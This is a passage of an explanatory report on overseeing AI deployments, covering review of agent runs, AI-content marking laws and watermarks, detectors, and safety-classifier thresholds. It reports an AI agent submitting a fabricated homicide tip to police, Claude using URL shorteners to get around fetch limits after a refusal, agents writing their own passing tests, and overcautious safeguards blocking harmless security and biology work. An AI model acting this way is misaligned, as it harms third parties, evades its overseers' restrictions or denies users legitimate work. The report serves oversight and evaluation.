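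When reviewing the result, many developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, though an agent can depart from its plan. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was right. But the agent often writes the tests itself, and a test of the new feature won't reveal that the agent unlocked a protected file. Developers skimmed long explanations for anything odd and tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

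Others were stricter, such as one developer who read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks, so these habits may work less well for the day-long runs that are common now.

People judge a stream of individual commands poorly, so it makes sense to ask them fewer questions about larger decisions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes this arrangement at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. Its engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and leave most other decisions to auto mode. One engineer switches back to approving actions by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. Anthropic picked this customer to promote its product, so the account shows that the arrangement is possible but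 not how well it usually works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Checking what actually changed

A transcript can be wrong about what happened. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used the agent to order a pizza. The participant believed the log, which recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two.

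A reviewer can avoid this mistake by checking the resulting state, such as the contents of the cart, the list of remaining branches, or the owner and permissions of each file. If the operator records these before and after a run, software can list the differences, and a person can judge whether the task called for each one. The comparison would reveal the deleted branches in the opening example even if the agent had never mentioned them.

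Yang and colleagues used such a check to score whole tasks. With the original requests, the final state matched the answer key in only 21% to 34% of tasks, depending on the product. When the rules were stated, Claude Code reached 94% and Codex 99%, but Qwen Code reached only 49%. Qwen Code no longer overstepped, but it often tried to write to files that it wasn't allowed to change and left its work unfinished. A reviewer who looked only for forbidden actions would have passed many of those runs.

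The method covers only what the operator records, and some harm doesn't show up in those records. If an agent copies a customer list to an outside website, the original list doesn't change. To detect the copying, the operator needs a record of what left its systems, and no later check can bring the data back.

### The cost of finding out late

The false police tip described at the start of this report got past every earlier check. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A check that relied on those instructions therefore had no clear rule against sending the tip, the same weakness that Yang and colleagues found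 in their tasks.

A check of the final product could easily have passed it too, because Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform an example task, and the model did so. Only someone who thought about where the form led would have seen a problem. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description of a suspect.

Reading the transcript the same day wouldn't have stopped the submission, but Anthropic could have told the police before anybody acted on the tip. The police heard about it 81 days later and, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports, criticised the company for the delay. If the site hadn't marked the tip as spam, investigators could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

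Delay also lets a fault recur. If one in a million of the imagined service's outputs were a false report to a public body, it would send ten a day. A reviewer who found the fault after one day could limit the damage to ten reports, but one who found it after 81 days would have 810 to trace and withdraw.

Other cases in Anthropic's October report would have been hard to recognise from a single action. Claude sometimes used URL shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Each request might look like an ordinary page visit on its own, but the refusal a few steps earlier shows what the agent was doing. According to Fortune, most of the behaviour in the report fits this pattern, in which Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. To see that, a reviewer has to connect several steps, and sometimes the records of several agents.

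Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That prevents another false tip from those tests, but it rules out any test that needs the real web. A less drastic rule would let agents read live pages but require a person to approve each form before it is submitted. Agents should submit forms much less often than they visit pages, so the reviewer might still be paying attention when a request arrives.

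## Checking whether content is AI-made and properly marked

The EU, California and China now require AI-made content to carry a mark or label, so an operator can break the law with an unmarked output even if nothing in it is objectionable. Operators therefore have to check that their own marks work. Platforms, newsrooms and teachers have the harder job of finding out whether AI made content that came from elsewhere.

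### Who has to mark what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires them to ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Deployers, which use such systems professionally, must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a spell-check doesn't count as review.

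These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one postponement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gave providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their outputs, and that period has now ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Providers don't have to mark source code, very short strings of characters, or output that only other machines process. Most of an agent's tool calls probably fall under the last exemption, but a tip submitted to a police website wouldn't, because a person is meant to read it. People who make deepfakes for private, non-professional purposes aren't deployers under the Act, so they don't have to label them.

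California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that it applies to publicly accessible services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the file, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms will have to detect and disclose this provenance data (information on where content came from).

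China's labelling measures have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and information in the file's metadata, and they also apply to platforms that distribute the content. A platform has to label an upload as AI-made if the metadata identifies it as AI-made, as possibly AI-made if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-made if the platform only finds signs of generation. The distinction is sensible because these kinds of evidence differ a lot in strength.

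### What the EU's code of practice requires

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a marking technique, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) does for companies that choose to sign it. It requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their marks.

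By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission considers the code adequate, so following it is probably the easiest way to demonstrate compliance, although under the code, signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signatories may add a detector that infers AI origin from the content itself, but it can't replace the marks. The code's drafters judged such detectors not mature enough to meet the law's requirements. A detection tool must also tell the user, where possible, which method produced the result. Users need this information because the methods prove different things.

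| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open | Effect of ordinary handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The signer made this statement about this exact file | The file never had metadata, or lost it | Copying keeps it; a screenshot loses it |
| Invisible watermark | The content very probably passed through a system that uses this watermark | Another system made it, or editing destroyed the watermark | Usually survives compression in images; rewriting weakens it in text |
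| Detector | The content resembles the AI-made examples used in training | The content comes from a new or unfamiliar generator | Depends on the detector, often with lower accuracy |

### Signed metadata

Most large companies use the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard. When an image generator finishes a picture, it writes a record, called a manifest, that identifies the tool and labels it as AI. It adds a hash of the picture and signs the manifest with a private key that only the company holds. The viewer's software later recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the company.

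After any edit, the hashes no longer match and the software reports a problem. Editing programs that support the standard avoid this by adding their own signed record of the change and linking it to the earlier one. A valid chain of records shows who claims to have done what to the picture, but not whether the claims are true. However, a forger would need a trusted key to make false claims.

Signed metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, and many websites strip metadata when they process an upload. The code requires signatories to keep existing metadata, as far as is technically feasible, when their AI systems edit a file. It only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata, so a properly marked picture can lose its manifest the first time someone posts it.

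### Invisible watermarks

Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the content itself, so a screenshot doesn't remove it. OpenAI uses SynthID alongside C2PA metadata for ChatGPT Images 2.5, and added it to supported GPT-Live speech on 31 July, two days before the EU's duties took effect. Google also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

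Text watermarking works because a language model can usually choose among several suitable next tokens. In a simplified version, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each possible token a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. It then favours tokens with a 1. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can recalculate the numbers and count the 1s.

In a text written by a person, about half the tokens will have a 1. Suppose the watermark raises that to 60%. A human text of 200 tokens would have about 100 ones, give or take 7, and a watermarked text would have about 120. If the detector flags texts with at least 122, it wrongly flags about one human text in 1,000, but it misses most of the watermarked ones. Longer texts are much easier:

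| Text | Average share of 1s | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 50% | 0.1% |
| Watermarked, 200 tokens | 60% | 41% |
| Watermarked, 800 tokens | 60% | 99.6% |
| Watermarked, 800 tokens, half of them replaced | 55% | 40% |

Replacing half the tokens halves the signal, and the detector then needs four times as much text to do equally well. Real edits weaken the signal more, because changing a word also changes the numbers for the tokens after it. Copying and pasting the text doesn't affect the watermark, but having another model translate or paraphrase the text removes most of it. SynthID's scoring is more elaborate than this example, but it accumulates evidence in the same way.

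The code requires a watermark in plain text of more than 200 tokens, even though the result may be less reliable than for very long text. Providers may therefore limit access to the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, so a teacher who wants to check an essay may not be able to use it.

A picture has far more room for a watermark. Suppose a generator raises or lowers the brightness of each of a million pixels by one level out of 255, following a secret random pattern. The detector measures each pixel's brightness relative to the picture's average, reverses the sign wherever the pattern lowered the brightness, and averages the results. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, an unmarked picture gives an average within about 0.05 of zero, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel. The marked picture gives an average of about 1,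 which is 20 times larger.

Even if compression destroyed three-quarters of the pattern, the average would still be 0.25, five times the typical error. But rotating or resizing the picture would stop a fixed pattern from lining up. SynthID instead uses neural networks to add and find the watermark, and Google trained them to withstand such changes. Someone may still be able to remove the watermark, for example by having another model redraw the picture.

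A watermark can also mislead people about a genuine photograph. If someone uploads a real photo of a politician taking a bribe and asks an AI tool to remove a lamp post, the result may carry the tool's watermark. The politician can then point to a positive test and call the whole scene fake. Detection tools could help by reporting which parts of a picture AI changed, which the code allows but doesn't require.

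Conversely, a negative result means only that the tool found no watermark it can read. OpenAI's public verification tool, for example, checks for OpenAI's own signals, so it could fail to flag a picture from another company's generator.

### Checking the operator's own marks

An operator reviewing its own outputs only has to find out whether the marks work. Software can check every file just before release. This is worth doing because an ordinary fault, such as an image-resizing step that drops metadata, can affect many outputs. If the fault affected one output in 1,000, the imagined service would release 10,000 unmarked outputs a day, the same as the number that break its content rules.

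The operator also needs to know whether the marks survive after release. It could take 1,000 marked images and test the effects of compressing them, cropping them, taking screenshots, and uploading them to popular platforms and downloading them again. For each treatment, it would record how many images still have valid metadata and how many still have a readable watermark. A combined figure could hide that one of the marks almost never survives.

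This test can't reveal false positives, because every image in it is AI-made. To measure false positives, the operator has to run its detection tool on images and recordings that it knows were made by people.

### Detectors for text

When there is no mark, a detector must rely on the content itself. Developers train it on examples of human and AI work, and it scores new content on how likely it is to be AI-made. Unlike the classifiers in earlier sections, it doesn't check for prohibited content.

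Detection can work very well for text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. The study's 1,992 passages included news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. It matched human passages with text from four models current in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

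The researchers argue that whoever uses a detector should first decide how many false accusations are acceptable. A university might set a cap of 0.5%, which allows the detector to flag at most one human text in 200. They adjusted each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compared how much AI text it still caught. This is fairer than comparing detectors at their makers' own thresholds, since a detector can appear to catch more AI text simply by flagging more texts.

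Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. Its rates of false accusations and misses were close to zero on medium and long passages, and it also did well on passages of under 50 words. It still detected AI text rewritten by StealthGPT, a "humanizer" designed to evade detectors. OriginalityAI and GPTZero were vulnerable to StealthGPT and unsuitable for very short texts. Jabarian and Imas consider the RoBERTa detector unsuitable for high-stakes uses. Pangram also cost the least of the commercial detectors per AI passage correctly flagged, about half as much as OriginalityAI.

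"Close to zero" still leaves room for error. Even if all 1,992 passages had come from people and a detector had flagged none, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.2%. At that rate, a university that checked 50,000 human-written essays could wrongly accuse about 100 students. The test also compared human text with AI text, whereas many students now write a draft and have a model improve it. A score for such an essay doesn't show how much help the student had or whether the rules allowed it. The four models are also several generations old, so a buyer should ask for results on models people use now.

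Punishing a student because of a detector's score alone would be unwise. A flag is a good reason to look at earlier drafts or ask the student about the essay, which can provide evidence that the detector can't.

### Detectors for other media

Image detectors can fail when a picture's subject differs from those in their training data. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that detectors trained only on harmless pictures did worse on explicit ones, and that training on more varied pictures helped. An operator that handles reports of sexual deepfakes therefore shouldn't judge a detector by its score on landscapes and portraits.

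Detecting cloned voices and video has the same problem, and some of its own. A phone line removes many of the high frequencies where a voice detector might find traces of generation, and a video platform compresses each upload again. A detector trained on clean studio recordings may therefore fail on a voicemail. Before buying a detector, an operator should test it on files that have gone through the channels where it will be used, and report the results for each channel separately.

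### Can people tell?

People are mostly poor at recognising AI-made content. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance. In six others, with 916 participants, the researchers concluded the opposite. In the remaining seven, they took no clear position.

The type of content made a difference. The review calculated 34 estimates of accuracy and counted how many were clearly above 50%:

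| Content | Estimates | Clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

This count is probably too pessimistic about a few skilled readers. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of people in each study, ignoring how many items each person judged. Two people who assessed application essays for a physical therapy course recognised AI-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with only two participants, the margin of error is so wide that the result doesn't count as better than chance. The review gives no pooled average because the studies differed too much.

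The results may be too optimistic for everyday readers, though, because most studies asked people to look for AI, and someone scrolling through a news feed usually gets no such prompt. In one study of 21 women, those told beforehand that they might be talking to a chatbot identified their partner with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who weren't told.

Even experts can't reliably label content as AI-made or not, so anyone testing a detector needs files of known origin, such as photographs straight from a camera and images straight from a generator. Human review of a detector's uncertain cases also helps much less here than it does for detecting nudity or threats, unless the reviewer can investigate where the file came from.

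### Deezer

The music streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

Deezer can't count on uploaders to label AI-made tracks, so it uses a detector. Music generators typically build up a waveform by repeatedly expanding a compressed version of the sound. Deezer's researchers have shown that this can leave faint, regularly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum that software can find but listeners don't notice. The peaks depend on how the generator works, so the detector may need retraining for a new generator. Changing a track's speed also moves the peaks, so it is an obvious way to try to evade detection.

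Suppose musicians upload another 90,000 human-made tracks a day. The table shows how many of these the detector would wrongly label as AI-made at three false positive rates. The rates are assumptions, not Deezer's figures.

| False positive rate | Human tracks wrongly labelled per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 164,000 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 33,000 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 3,300 |

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the cap that Jabarian and Imas used for text, more than 99% of the labels would still be correct if the detector found nearly all the AI tracks, because AI tracks are so common among the uploads. But a musician releasing a human-made 12-track album would have about a 6% chance of at least one track being wrongly labelled as AI-made, if the errors were independent. That track would also disappear from recommendations, where new musicians may find much of their audience.

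Missing an AI track usually does less damage than wrongly flagging a human-made one. AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use software to play tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties. A service can look for that in listening patterns without knowing who or what made the music. Deezer therefore has good reason to set a high threshold for flagging tracks, accept that it will miss some AI tracks and give musicians a quick way to appeal.

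An easy way to estimate an AI-music detector's false positive rate is to run it on recordings made before music generators existed, since every flag on those would be wrong. The estimate might be slightly too low, because recent human recordings use newer production software and may resemble AI music more closely.

### Is marking worthwhile if some models don't comply?

Sceptics point out that the people most likely to deceive can avoid marks. The EU's marking duty applies to AI systems, so a company whose image service uses an open-weight model has to mark its pictures. But the code of practice only encourages the model's developer to build in a watermark. Someone who downloads the model can often switch off a watermark by deleting a few lines of code, and has no duty to label deepfakes made for private purposes.

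The unmarked images may also be among the most convincing. In one study in Ramos's review, participants recognised 63.7% of AI-generated images overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, has signed the code, but that doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. For open-source systems, the code also drops the requirement to forbid users from removing metadata, and the provider only has to alert them to good practice in the documentation.

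Marking could even make deception easier if people start to assume that anything without a label is real. Companies that signed the code also have doubts. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) quotes Meta's warning that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people" and reports that Google worries about added regulatory complexity.

Supporters can reply that marks are useful even if they miss some AI-made pictures. Most people make AI pictures with popular services and have no reason to remove the marks. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, 300 of them AI-made, and 200 of those still have a readable mark. Checking for marks takes seconds and identifies two-thirds of the AI pictures. Of the remaining 800 pictures, 12.5% are AI-made, down from 30% of the original 1,000. Those 100 AI pictures probably include nearly all the deliberate fakes, so the newsroom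 still has to investigate any remaining picture that matters, but it has fewer to investigate.

California is also trying to reach open-weight models through the websites that distribute them. The National Law Review says the state's law covers "hosting platforms", which it describes as sites or apps that offer a generative system's source code or model weights for download. According to AGORA, the law prohibits these platforms from distributing systems that don't comply. That should make generators that don't mark their output harder for casual users to find, though it won't stop people from sharing the files elsewhere.

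Marking AI-made content seems worthwhile for sorting ordinary content but a poor defence against planned deception. Marking genuine recordings may be more useful in those cases. California's law will require makers of cameras and other recording devices to embed provenance information by default. A newsroom could then ask a witness for the original file and check that it came from a camera, which is easier than proving that no AI was involved. This check can still fail, because someone can use a real camera to photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen.

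## Choosing the point at which a classifier blocks or flags

An operator that sets a threshold trades missed breaches against wrongly blocked outputs. The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how rare breaches are.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision follows from recall, the false positive rate and prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

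The top line is the share of all outputs that the classifier flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

Suppose a classifier on the imagined service has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 9,500 of the day's 10,000 breaches, but also 49,950 of the 9,990,000 acceptable outputs, so its precision is only 16%. Perfect recall would raise precision to 17%. Keeping recall at 95% but cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave 4,995 false flags and raise precision to about 66%.

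The table shows the precision of the same two classifiers at other levels of prevalence, with recall still at 95%.

| Prevalence | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 65.7% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 16.0% | 65.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% | 16.0% |

A vendor can truthfully advertise a precision of 95.5% for the first classifier if it uses a test set in which 10% of items are breaches. Raising the threshold alone usually won't get the buyer from the first column to the second, because it would also lower recall.

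### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Suppose four breaches score 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and five acceptable outputs score 0.35, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 20% |
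| 0.15 | 100% | 20% |

The area under this curve is the AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for image classifiers. In this example, the breach scores higher than the acceptable output in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. The classifier ranks the outputs well, but a threshold of 0.5 still misses three of the four breaches.

The self-harm result in the image study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues follows the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.95 but a recall of 14.9%. The percentages imply that OpenAI's free tool flagged about 15 images, 14 of them correctly, and missed about 80 others that showed self-harm.

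Lowering the threshold to catch those images also flags more images that aren't breaches. The study also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered until every breach is caught. For self-harm it was 0.66 on a test set where about 6% of the images showed self-harm, and it would be lower on a service where such images are rarer.

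A high AUC can also make a classifier look better than it is. At 0.1% prevalence, an operator can rarely accept a false positive rate above 1%, so 99% of the ROC curve's false positive range covers thresholds it would never use. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an argument that a summary over all possible cost ratios is "worthless" if the operator already knows which part of the curve it needs.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme example, a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false positive rate was limited to 1%.

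Suppose 85% of breaches and 5% of acceptable outputs all score 1, so no threshold can separate them. To get the false positive rate down to 1%, the operator would have to ignore four-fifths of the flags at random, which would cut recall from 85% to 17%. The researchers were promoting their own classifier, which doesn't reason, and tested only one classifier that does. But any judge model that returns only "yes" or "no" has the same limitation.

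### Turning costs into a threshold

An operator can calculate a threshold from what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an output breaks the rule. If the operator blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If the operator releases it, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

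*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets the threshold from the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should block outputs with more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being unacceptable. Some of the blocked outputs will be almost 98% likely to be acceptable. Elkan points out that a bank may likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

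A threshold of 50% treats a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators would say they believe. The severity of a mistake can also vary within one rule. For the intimate images discussed earlier, an operator might decide that missing a grade 3 image is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a grade 1 image only three times as bad. It would then block suspected grade 3 images at probabilities above 2% and suspected grade 1 images at probabilities above 25%.

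The formula doesn't supply the costs, and the scores have no natural cutoff. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), which tests language models for risky behaviour, found that detection rates fell steadily as the threshold rose. For one model, glm-5, the rate fell from 48.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 2.9% at 0.5. The paper concludes that choosing a threshold "inevitably involves normative judgments about acceptable risk levels".

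### Calibration

The cost rule works only if a score of 2% means a 2% chance of a breach. A classifier is calibrated if about 20% of the outputs it scores at 20% are breaches, and likewise for every other score. To check this, the operator sorts labelled outputs into groups by score, then compares the average score in each group with the share of breaches. A reliability diagram plots the results.

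Researchers often reduce the chart to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They usually group verdicts by how confident the classifier was, whether it said "safe" or "unsafe":

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 800 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 98% but only 88% are correct, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 70% and 65% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

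Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine classifiers and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for responses. On a set of deliberate attacks, one classifier had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Newer models are somewhat better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an ECE of 8.75% for their own classifier and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

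Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because the services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. If the cost rule gives a threshold of 2%, an operator using such a service therefore shouldn't enter that number directly.

A low ECE isn't enough either. A classifier that gave every output on the imagined service a 0.1% chance of being a breach would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which outputs to block or flag. The operator should also check the scores near its threshold. Of 1,000 outputs that score about 2%, around 20 should be breaches. If reviewers find 100, the scores understate the risk and the threshold is too high. Labelling 1,000 short outputs takes one person about a day.

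One simple way to correct the scores is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. Dividing by 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 98% (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 87.5% (7 to 1). The operator chooses the divisor that best fits its labelled examples. The order of the scores stays the same, so the ROC curve doesn't change. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the researchers' own classifier from 4.3% to 1.5%.

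### When live traffic differs from the training data

Developers often train classifiers on sets in which about half the examples are breaches. On a live service with far fewer breaches, the scores will then be much too high. Elkan proved how to correct them, and the result is simplest in odds:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of a breach in live traffic / odds of a breach in training)

If half the training examples were breaches, the odds of a breach were 1 to 1 in training, but they are 1 to 999 on the imagined service. A raw score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 999 on the service, or a 0.9% chance of a breach. An output needs a raw score of about 95% to reach the 2% chance that the cost rule requires. An operator that mistakenly blocked everything with a raw score above 2% would block some outputs with only about a 0.002% chance of being breaches.

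The correction assumes that only the mix of breaches and acceptable outputs has changed, and that each kind looks the same as it did in training. This is rarely true of live traffic. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for two calibrated image-safety systems so that they would wrongly flag 5% of safe images. On new data, the systems wrongly flagged 17.4% and 19.5%. At those rates, the imagined service would have at least 1.7 million false flags a day instead of 500,000.

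Rankings seem to hold up better than probabilities under such changes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a safety classifier's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, the best ECE was about 21%, but all the models still ranked the verdicts well. It therefore makes sense for an operator to trust a classifier's ranking more than its percentages, and to set the threshold using labelled outputs from its own service. The operator should recheck the threshold whenever the model or its users change.

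### Why one threshold isn't enough

In the image study, OpenAI's free tool had almost the same AUC for violence, sexual content and self-harm, between 0.92 and 0.95. But at the shared threshold of 0.5, its recall ranged from 68.6% for violence to 14.9% for self-harm. An operator that used 0.5 for all three would catch a much smaller share of self-harm images than of violent ones, without having decided that self-harm mattered less.

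Default thresholds can also be wrong for particular languages. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test on South-East Asian languages and cultures, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1. Copying that threshold would be a mistake, because the one that gives the best F1 depends on how common breaches are in the test.

Suppose instead that a classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of acceptable English texts and 3% of acceptable Swahili ones. The operator can raise the Swahili threshold until both rates are 0.3%, but the classifier will then miss more harmful Swahili texts. Separate thresholds let the operator trade one kind of error for the other in Swahili, but reducing both requires a better classifier.

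An operator can justify different thresholds for the same text when the users differ. Suppose people planning harm are 1,000 times as likely as others to ask a certain question about viruses. If one in 10,000 members of the public who ask about viruses is planning harm, a member of the public who asks this question has about a 9% chance of being one of them. For vetted scientists, if one in a million is planning harm, the chance is 0.1%. An operator that blocks the question when the chance exceeds 2% would block it from the public and answer it for the scientists.

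According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted security and life sciences professionals. An operator can also sell one classifier to customers with different rules. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores risk from 0 to 100 and suggests acting above 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one.

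### Two thresholds

With two thresholds, the operator blocks outputs that score above the higher one, releases those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The cost rule can set both thresholds. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss 50 and a human review 0.2, and, for simplicity, that the reviewer is always right.

- Releasing is cheaper than reviewing when 50 × *p* < 0.2, so the lower threshold is 0.4%.
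- Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when 1 − *p* < 0.2, so the upper threshold is 80%.

If more outputs score between 0.4% and 80% than the reviewers can handle, the operator can narrow that range by raising the penalty assigned to each review. With a penalty of 0.8, people review only outputs that score between 1.6% and 20%. At 0.98, the two thresholds meet at about 2%, and no outputs go to review.

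The middle group can also go to a more powerful model. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a video classifier whose fast first stage decides alone when it is at least 90% confident. On validation data, this stage settled 67.4% of cases with 94.9% accuracy and passed on the rest.

Having somebody else check the cases a classifier is least confident about can greatly lower its error rate on the rest, if its confidence reflects its accuracy. The non-reasoning classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* was wrong in 17.2% of cases overall. When it passed on the half it was least confident about, its error rate on the other half was 5.5%, which implies an error rate of about 29% on the cases it passed on.

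If a classifier is poorly calibrated, it can leave far more cases for human review than planned. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that an uncalibrated classifier would decide at least 80% of cases without human review, but on three new benchmarks it decided only 34% to 42%. An operator that had hired enough reviewers for a fifth of its outputs would need about three times as many. After calibration, the classifier decided roughly three-quarters of cases.

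A chatbot user won't wait an hour for a reviewer, so the middle option between allowing and blocking may have to be something other than human review. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic allows, monitors or blocks prompts about cybersecurity. For agents, *Safety Sentry* (2026) decides whether to execute an action, ask the user about it or refuse it. Changing its threshold moves only the boundary between executing and asking, so an operator can reduce interruptions without allowing more of the actions that the system would refuse. Asking helps only if users read the question, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly approved dangerous commands.

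### Who bears the false positives

The cost rule doesn't specify whose losses to count. A wrongly blocked user loses an answer, while people harmed by an output the classifier misses may never have used the service. The operator may care most about its own reputation.

The case for a strict threshold is strongest where a single miss could kill many people. If a miss is a million times as harmful as a false alarm, the operator should block any output with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being a breach. But the operator can't realistically label enough outputs to check whether scores that low are accurate, so in practice it blocks a whole topic.

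When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it knowingly blocked some harmless biology requests. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and such people know how to make their requests look like ordinary research. The alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. Blocked users still got an answer from a less capable model.

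Users had good reason to complain, though. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, saying that Fable rejected "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" if they were loosely related to cybersecurity. Matt Suiche, another security expert, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. The head of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

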